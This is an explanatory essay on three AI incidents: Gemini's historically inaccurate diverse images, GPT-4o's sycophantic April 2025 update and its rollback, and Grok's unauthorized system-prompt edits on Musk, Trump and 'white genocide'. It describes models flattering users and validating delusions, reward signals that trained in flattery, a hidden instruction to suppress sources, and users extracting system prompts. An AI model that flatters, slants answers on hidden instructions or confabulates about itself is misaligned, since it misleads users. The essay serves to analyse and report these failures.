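OpenAI's rule, as published, had the same weakness that Google later admitted to. The prompt "a pope" specifies neither race nor gender, so a system that applied the rule literally would vary both, just as it would for "a firefighter." Ars Technica said OpenAI's method produced some awkward pictures at first, and suggested they drew less attention because OpenAI was then a much smaller company than Google.

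### Why the fault was easy to prove

Anyone with access to Gemini could type the same prompt and see what came back, and for many prompts history supplied the right answer. Not all the famous examples were equally clear, however. Robertson and The Washington Post between them give enough detail to compare them:

| Request | What Gemini drew | Was it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A German soldier from 1943 | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman | Yes. The army's soldiers were men, and nearly all white |
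| A US senator from the 1800s | Three women of colour and an Asian American man | Yes. The first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922 |
| A Founding Father of America | Four men, none of them white | Yes. The founders were all white |
| A pope | An Indian woman and a Black man | The woman is, since the Church bars women. Several Black cardinals were thought possible future popes |
| A Viking | A non-white man and a Black woman | Mostly. Archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain |
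| An American woman | Mostly or only women of colour | No single picture is wrong, only the proportions |

A single genuine output proves the fault in each of the first three rows, but to show a skew in the last row, someone would have to run the prompt many times and count the results. About six in ten American women are white, so four picked at random would include no white woman about 2.6% of the time (0.4 to the fourth power). If a thousand people each asked a generator with no skew for four American women, about 26 would get a set with no white woman, and those are the sets people would post on X. When Robertson herself asked for an American woman, her results included two who looked white.

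Reporters' other tests gave mixed results too. On 21 February, Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" returned groups of almost exclusively white men, while her request for senators gave the result shown in the table. Her colleague got the German soldiers from the mobile app the same day. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and others, and Gemini drew white people. The Post concluded that it was unclear how widespread the problem was, and Google never published how often it occurred.

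Google paused the feature two days after Lussier's post, and its public statements did not dispute that the pictures were genuine. A developer can answer a complaint about declining quality by asking for better evidence, as OpenAI did in July 2023, but a picture of an Asian woman in a Nazi-era uniform already shows the problem. Press coverage and political controversy surely added to the pressure on Google.

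### The charge of intent

Critics accused Google of bias as well as inaccuracy. Musk called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational", according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), and some accounts on X described a plot to avoid showing white people. The Montana Department of Justice (2024) also alleged bias in a letter to Google on 28 February, writing that recent revelations suggested the company had put outputs "in line with Google's political bias" ahead of accuracy. Its examples included famous physicists of the 1600s and Google's founders, drawn with the wrong race or sex.

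Raghavan denied on Google's behalf that the inaccuracies were deliberate, writing, "This wasn't what we intended". Hassabis said that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’*, 2024).

Google intended to vary the people in Gemini's pictures, and said so from the first day. The dispute was about whether it also intended to vary them where that was historically inaccurate. The pictures are not enough to settle this, because Gemini would have drawn a Black Founding Father whether Google had decided to falsify the past or an engineer had written a rule for all pictures of people and forgotten about history.

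Someone trying to flatter minorities would be unlikely to depict them as German soldiers in 1943, so those images look more like the result of a rule applied indiscriminately. The one-sided refusals are better evidence for the critics, because they suggest that something in Gemini's instructions or training made it treat requests for images of white people differently. But the refusals don't show whether anyone chose that difference or whether it arose from training meant to prevent racist pictures.

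Evidence of intent would have to come from inside Google, in the form of the instructions themselves, the results of tests before launch, or messages between the people responsible. Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear* reported, citing unnamed people close to the project, that the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before launch. Pirate Wires was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and nobody outside could check its sources. If the report is accurate, Google released a product with a fault it knew about. That would be seriously careless, but it wouldn't show that Google wanted the fault.

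Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, also blamed carelessness. At a gathering in San Francisco he said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation", and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reported the remarks on 4 March, Brin also said that the company did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and that this was not intentional. He thought deep testing of any rival's text model would also turn up answers that felt far left. Brin had an interest in blaming carelessness rather than intent, but his admission was still damaging, since a few dozen historical prompts would have exposed the fault before launch. He did not say what Google had tested. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the people doing this work at Google probably lacked the resources to do it correctly in the time they had.

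### Pichai's memo and the return of people

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on the evening of 27 February. Albergotti (2024) published the memo in Semafor under the headline *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, and Google confirmed it. The memo covered text as well as images, because users had by then found Gemini comparing Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, better launch procedures, and more thorough evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

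In the memo, Pichai used "shown bias" to describe the system's output, and he didn't say that anyone at Google had wanted it. Fortune (2024) soon blurred this distinction by reporting that Pichai had said the company betrayed its users' trust "by openly exhibiting favoritism toward ethnic minorities and people of color", words that are not in the memo. Albergotti thought that nobody at Google had set out to depict the pope as a woman, and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong.

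Pichai and Brin both claimed quick progress. Pichai wrote of "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts", and Brin said that Gemini should be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". Those test cases presumably included the prompts that had embarrassed Google, and a fix aimed at those prompts may do little for untested ones. Neither man published the cases or the scores, so outsiders could only have checked the claims by running prompts themselves, which they couldn't do for pictures of people during the pause.

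Hassabis said on 26 February that he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. Before it returned, Google also had to answer for faulty search summaries in May 2024. Gemini resumed generating images of people at the end of August, six months after the pause, using a newer model called Imagen 3. Google offered the feature first to paying subscribers and did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people.

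## GPT-4o's sycophantic update, April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or question them. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users so heavily that they complained almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within five days. The company then explained which checks it had run before release and admitted that some of its testers had sensed a problem, a fuller account than Google had given of Gemini's pictures the year before.

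### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "Improved both intelligence and personality", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days and by Sunday concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

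Altman was blunter on X, writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). On Tuesday he added that free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

In its first explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Willison (2025), the software developer who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, called the post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer account, which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

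### What users posted

Many of the examples were funny. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and advised investing $30,000 in it. The writer Tim Urban pasted some chapters of his manuscript into ChatGPT and reported that he felt like Mark Twain.

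Other replies were alarming. When someone told GPT-4o that they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the model also reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* mentioned replies that egged on users who appeared to be having psychotic episodes.

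Flattery is harder to prove from one reply than a historical error is. Urban is a successful author, and his chapters may have deserved the praise. But no sensible adviser would endorse the absurd business plans, so readers could recognise the model's praise for them as flattery, just as they could check Gemini's German soldiers against history books. The Reddit user also shared the prompt, so other people could try it until the rollback. Nolan pointed out that the behaviour contradicted the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

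None of the posts showed how often GPT-4o flattered people, and OpenAI did not publish a figure. But unlike in July 2023, the company did not dispute the complaints. It had its own usage data and could go back to a version from a few weeks earlier.

### The system prompt that took the blame

The first explanation to circulate wrongly attributed the sycophancy to the system message, and it came partly from inside OpenAI. After the Sunday fix, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an "antidote". Willison asked whether anyone had both versions of the message. A user known for tricking models into revealing their instructions had extracted them, and Willison published the differences.

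The old prompt told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe". The new one dropped this and told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The change looked like an admission that the old phrase had caused the flattery, and on 30 April Willison wrote that without a denial he had decided to believe this. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase was not the cause. Other observers said that it had been in the prompt long before the flattery became a problem.

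The fix removed a phrase from the system prompt and added an instruction not to flatter people, so it is easy to wrongly conclude that the old phrase caused the flattery. The new instruction may reduce flattery whatever its cause. Only removing the old phrase and changing nothing else could have shown what the phrase did. Outsiders could have approximated that test through the API, but only if the API served the same model as ChatGPT.

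### How the update could have taught flattery

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals score a model's replies in training. On 2 May, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

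OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them, and each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial by itself. Combining them can still go wrong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the score 1.2 points towards the flattering answer. With any one change, the honest answer still wins by 1.8 points, so testing the changes separately reveals no problem. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.6 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery whenever such a choice comes up. Reward signals can also spread trivial verbal habits, as they did with ChatGPT's goblin metaphors in 2025 and 2026.

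The thumbs data is a plausible cause of the sycophancy because people rate a reply when they read it, and praise feels good at that moment. They learn whether the advice was good only later, if at all. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had hinted at this by stating that OpenAI had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams at OpenAI "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI has published no ablation to support that, such as a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and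 thumbs-down data. The rollback removed every change together, so it could not show which one mattered.

Later research suggests that the mechanism is real but weaker than in the popular account, in which people simply reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies. The researchers used a language model to grade how agreeable each reply was, then compared the preferred replies with the others.

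| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing the more helpful reply | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users, comparing replies usually from different models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

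People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, and much of that preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The preference is worrying when the user is wrong, and on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena but −2.3% in Community Alignment. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably resemble the Arena votes most, since both come from ordinary users judging replies to their own questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

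The same study tested two other possible sources of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using automated graders that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had picked because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. The graders that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although such a profile is not the same as ChatGPT's memory feature.

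### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

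None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Their investigation, published in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It gives a fuller account of the decision, which OpenAI had described only briefly. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH did too much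 to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both may be true if the testers never used the word in their formal feedback, and OpenAI did say it had discussed the risk "for a while". But over-the-top validation is sycophancy, whatever the testers called it, so the postmortem probably made their warning sound vaguer than it was.

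An earlier warning had come from users in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails had put "this new behaviour" on the company's radar. The senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so a search of user complaints would not have found the problem. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

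### Why the testers lost and the public won

OpenAI has said that it chose to launch because users in the test responded well, and that this was "the wrong call". The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time. OpenAI overruled testers who design models for a living, but it concedes that their verdicts involve "judgment and taste". If they had often disliked a new tone that users later came to like, overruling them again was defensible. OpenAI hasn't said how often they had objected before, or how often they had turned out to be right.

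The A/B test deserved much less trust than it got. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, and the update added a reward signal based on the same kind of data. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The test also counted usage, which flattery may well increase. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that challenged them, and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

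Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, suggested another reason on X during the rollback. She compared the update to New Coke, the sweeter drink that beat the original in Coca-Cola's taste tests in the 1980s and then failed in the shops. She guessed that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but people hate it when every answer flatters them. If she was right, the test measured a real preference but gave the wrong result because it compared only single replies.

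After the release, OpenAI withdrew the update on evidence that was, in form, no better than the testers'. Individual users said the replies felt wrong, without any controlled comparison, but they had the exact wording of replies that nobody at OpenAI could defend. The company also had two days of usage data from its whole user base, though it has never said what the data showed.

OpenAI also had a stronger incentive to listen by the time users complained. By April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, and acting on the testers' concerns would have meant giving up a version that did well on it. By Sunday, OpenAI faced ridicule if it ignored the users. I suspect this mattered more than any difference in the quality of the evidence, but OpenAI's posts neither confirm nor rule this out. Its first post thanked the users and did not mention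 the testers, who had noticed the same problem earlier.

### Whether the rollback fixed it

OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also applied to GG, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already sycophantic, the stated cause cannot fully explain the problem, because the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was only added in the April update.

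Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025) that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He tested ChatGPT himself to find out what such tests would have shown before the launch and whether the rollback had fixed the problem. Users had stopped posting screenshots, but that could not show whether the rollback had worked, because mild flattery is not funny enough to post.

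Measuring sycophancy is difficult because researchers disagree about what to count. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) compares the common methods. Some researchers tell the model about an invented user and see whether its answers shift to suit that person. Others ask "Are you sure about that?" after a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it, which may only show that the model is easily confused. Many use a second language model to judge the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so their grader first labels the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

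Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. Reddit's verdicts can be wrong, and the human replies probably reflect American norms, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the size of the gap shows that sycophancy was common across the industry and not limited to OpenAI's April update.

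Cheng, Lee and colleagues also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot pushed back, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in March 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. It reports that, overall, AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

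Most studies of sycophancy call the models through an API, but the complaints of April 2025 were about the ChatGPT app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to models both ways and found that their social sycophancy differed. Finding little flattery through the API therefore doesn't refute a user's report of flattery in the app.

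Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic examined how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, and described these two subjects as exceptions among those it examined. OpenAI has not given a comparable base rate for April 2025.

### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

In August 2025 users protested a change in the opposite direction. On 6–7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most people. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Within hours thousands of users were posting petitions and testimonials under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

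In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many people objected simply to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and OpenAI had claimed 500 million weekly users in April, so they cannot show what most users wanted. The protesters also did not need to prove a fault, since nobody disputed that OpenAI had removed the model.

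Some protesters made claims about quality. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English-speaking one who found that the new version struggled with reasoning. The protests returned when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 30% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

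Users often complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher on detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat lower on avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

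Keeman and Keeman's data don't fully support their conclusion that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They tested the smallest GPT-5 model through the API, not the model that had replaced GPT-4o in the app, and the scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to appear. Their empathy rubric may also have missed what users meant by warmth, some of which was probably flattery.

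In April, users who enjoyed the flattery had little reason to post about it, though Transformer noticed that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, they had good reason to complain, while users who preferred GPT-5 kept quiet. A company that simply followed the loudest complaints would have removed the flattery in the spring and restored it in the summer. OpenAI did nearly that, but it brought GPT-4o back as an option, not as the default.

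### What became of the promised checks

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. That policy would have reversed its April decision to launch. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It conceded that it had not proactively announced the April update. This was true of its formal channels, though Altman had posted about the update on X.

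Afterwards, OpenAI decided to speed up its existing work on sycophancy evaluations. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, the first figure amounts to about 560,000 people. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI's release notes now record small changes too, including edits to a system prompt.

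The promise to block launches is harder to check, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no release that OpenAI had stopped on these grounds by November 2025, but they do describe renewed commercial pressure. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and ChatGPT began to offer a choice of personalities, including "friendly".

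## Grok's political outputs and prompt changes, February and May 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in an app and replies publicly when they tag its account on X, the social network xAI bought in March 2025. In February and again in May 2025, users showed that Grok was mishandling a political subject. Both times, xAI confirmed within about two days that someone had changed the system prompt without permission. The prompt caused the problem in both cases, whereas outsiders were wrong to blame ChatGPT's system prompt for its flattery that April.

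In February, users had the wording of the instruction, which would have been very hard to detect from Grok's answers alone. In May, the effect on Grok's answers was obvious, but no one outside xAI had a reliable copy of the instruction that caused it.

### The instruction that users found in February

Musk introduced Grok 3 on 17 February as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Within days, users posted replies in which Grok said that Musk or Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI quickly added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject. In other conversations, Grok called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation.

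That weekend some users turned on Grok's "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning, and asked who spread the most misinformation. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reported that the reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. eWeek reported that another user asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking for sources on that question, and that the list included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the same line.

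The line controlled which sources Grok used, so its answers could have looked ordinary. Grok would have built each reply from the remaining sources, and a screenshot of the reply would not have shown that others were missing.

Babuschkin confirmed the change on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without checking with anyone, thinking it would help. In a separate post he wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

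Babuschkin's confirmation settles that the instruction in Grok's system prompt was real, because he had no reason to admit to one that did not exist. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of his account, because outsiders could not check who the employee was or what Musk knew. It also isn't clear how the change went live. Babuschkin's first account suggests that nobody reviewed it, and Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" The Decoder, however, reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update.

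Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should" because xAI left its prompts open to view. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post, since disappeared, in which Babuschkin wrote that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Users did find the line within a week of Grok 3's launch, which supports his argument. But the same prompt told Grok never to display the prompt, which Babuschkin said was only to keep it from slipping into replies by accident.

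Some people doubted that removing the line had ended the problem. When Fortune tried the users' questions in February, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". By 13 April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump, however its reporter phrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, but The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control not visible in the prompt. In mid-May, however, AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reported that Grok had recently named Musk as the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X". A few questions from one reporter are not enough to show whether Grok's answers differed because of a deliberate change, chance, or different web search results.

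### South Africa in replies about baseball

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in replies to people who had asked about something else. The phrase refers here to a conspiracy theory that white farmers in South Africa are being systematically exterminated. South African police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and are mostly motivated by theft. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often promoted the theory, and that week the United States had admitted a first group of white South Africans as refugees.

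Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When one user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok gave a roughly correct answer (twice since 2020), then added a paragraph about farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song. A baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and received them along with a monologue on attacks against white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok also raised the subject with users who asked about a dog, cartoons or a wrestling match. When users complained that a reply was off-topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

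CNBC reproduced the behaviour while it lasted, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also reproduced it by sending Grok a photo she had taken at a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Newsday (2025) reported that Grok's answer began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial."

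The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone then deleted many of them. xAI, the company under suspicion, owned X and so controlled the site that held the evidence. After the deletions, the public record consisted largely of users' screenshots and reporters' copies. It was therefore important that CNBC and Golbeck had reproduced the behavior before xAI fixed the fault, because nobody could do so afterward.

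xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday, 15 May, it posted that "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X" at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies and "core values".

### Why the irrelevance was strong evidence

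A language model receives the system prompt, any search results or earlier posts, and the user's question as one continuous text, and it computes each next word from all of that text. It has no separate place for instructions that apply only sometimes, so a system prompt line about one subject is present in every conversation, including those about baseball. If the line should apply only to certain questions, the model has to work out which ones.

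An instruction to supply a particular response can affect any reply. If a furniture shop tells its chatbot, "Our sofas are on sale until Sunday. Make sure customers know," the shop may want the chatbot to mention the sale to people shopping for a sofa, but someone who asks about parking will probably hear about it too. The line added to Grok's prompt in February was also present in every conversation, but it had no effect unless Grok was using sources about Musk, Trump and misinformation.

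The short questions people asked Grok on X may have made this worse. A photo of a dog with the words "is this true?" contains no claim to check, so an instruction about South Africa could be the clearest topic in the text Grok received. Golbeck thought someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended. xAI has not published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether its author left out a condition, wrote one that the model misjudged, or wanted the subject raised everywhere.

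Grok brought up South African politics in an answer about HBO, and readers could see that the subject was irrelevant whatever their views on it. Users would have had a harder time showing that Grok had misbehaved if it had only given slanted answers to questions about South Africa. The slant might have come from its training data or from leading questions, and readers would have disagreed about whether the answers were slanted at all.

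Hypothetical numbers show how unlikely it was that these irrelevant replies arose by chance. Suppose an unaltered Grok brings up South Africa in one in 100,000 replies to unrelated questions, which is probably an overestimate, and that Golbeck and CNBC each asked 100 such questions. Each would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing such a reply, and the chance that both would see one is about one in a million. Both did, and Golbeck found that what she asked hardly mattered. The replies also made nearly the same points each time, although a model's wording normally varies. The cause had to be something common to all the conversations.

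This still does not prove that a line in the prompt was the cause. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot in which researchers had amplified the internal activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. A change inside a model can therefore produce the same kind of fixation as an instruction. Grok could also search posts on X, where South Africa was a popular subject that week, so a search fault might have kept returning the same posts.

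Two computer scientists told 404 Media that they suspected Grok's prompt because the behaviour had appeared and vanished within a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Editing a prompt is much quicker than changing a model's internals. The investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the replies looked like the result of "a recently applied patch". xAI's statement confirmed that the prompt was responsible. Nobody outside the company learned how many of Grok's replies that day had the fault.

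### What Grok's own account was worth

Many people had already accepted Grok's own explanation. When one X user asked why it was obsessed with "white genocide", Grok replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address it. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) printed in full a longer answer that Grok gave Fortune. In it, Grok wrote that it had been "explicitly directed to accept the narrative" as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, and that this conflicted with its "core design". But when CNBC asked whether it was specifically programmed to promote "white genocide", Grok said it wasn't.

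A model can often repeat its system prompt accurately because the prompt is part of the text it is given. It has no such access to who wrote a line of the prompt, why they wrote it, or what was done in its own training. If a user asks about these things, the model generates a plausible answer the same way it generates any other text. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison complains that chatbots are "infuriating" on questions about themselves, and he attributes this to their training data being older than the product they run in.

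Grok's answer in Fortune mixes these kinds of claim. It correctly said that Grok had received an instruction, as xAI confirmed later that day. Its account of what the instruction said is plausible, but xAI has not confirmed it, and many of Grok's replies fit it badly. The answer about HBO called both sides' narratives doubtful, and another reply noted that courts dismissed "white genocide" as a myth. Grok's training may have partly counteracted the instruction, or the instruction may have differed somewhat from Grok's description. The claim that the instruction "overrode my usual process" is a guess, since a model cannot observe its own calculations and report on them.

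The timing also casts doubt on Grok's explanation. Fortune published its article on Thursday morning, by which time the strange replies had stopped and Grok was again calling "white genocide" a debunked claim. If xAI had already restored the old prompt, the line was no longer in Grok's prompt. But Grok could still search X, where people had spent a day arguing that its creators had instructed it, and it may have repeated their theory. Its answers to later questions had the same weakness. When a user asked why its replies were disappearing, Grok wrote that X's moderation policies "likely play a role".

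### How people checked extracted prompts

The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the changed wording of its prompt. Platformer warned readers not to trust a chatbot on this, "Grok in particular". That caution was right for text extracted only once, but there are ways to test whether an extraction is accurate.

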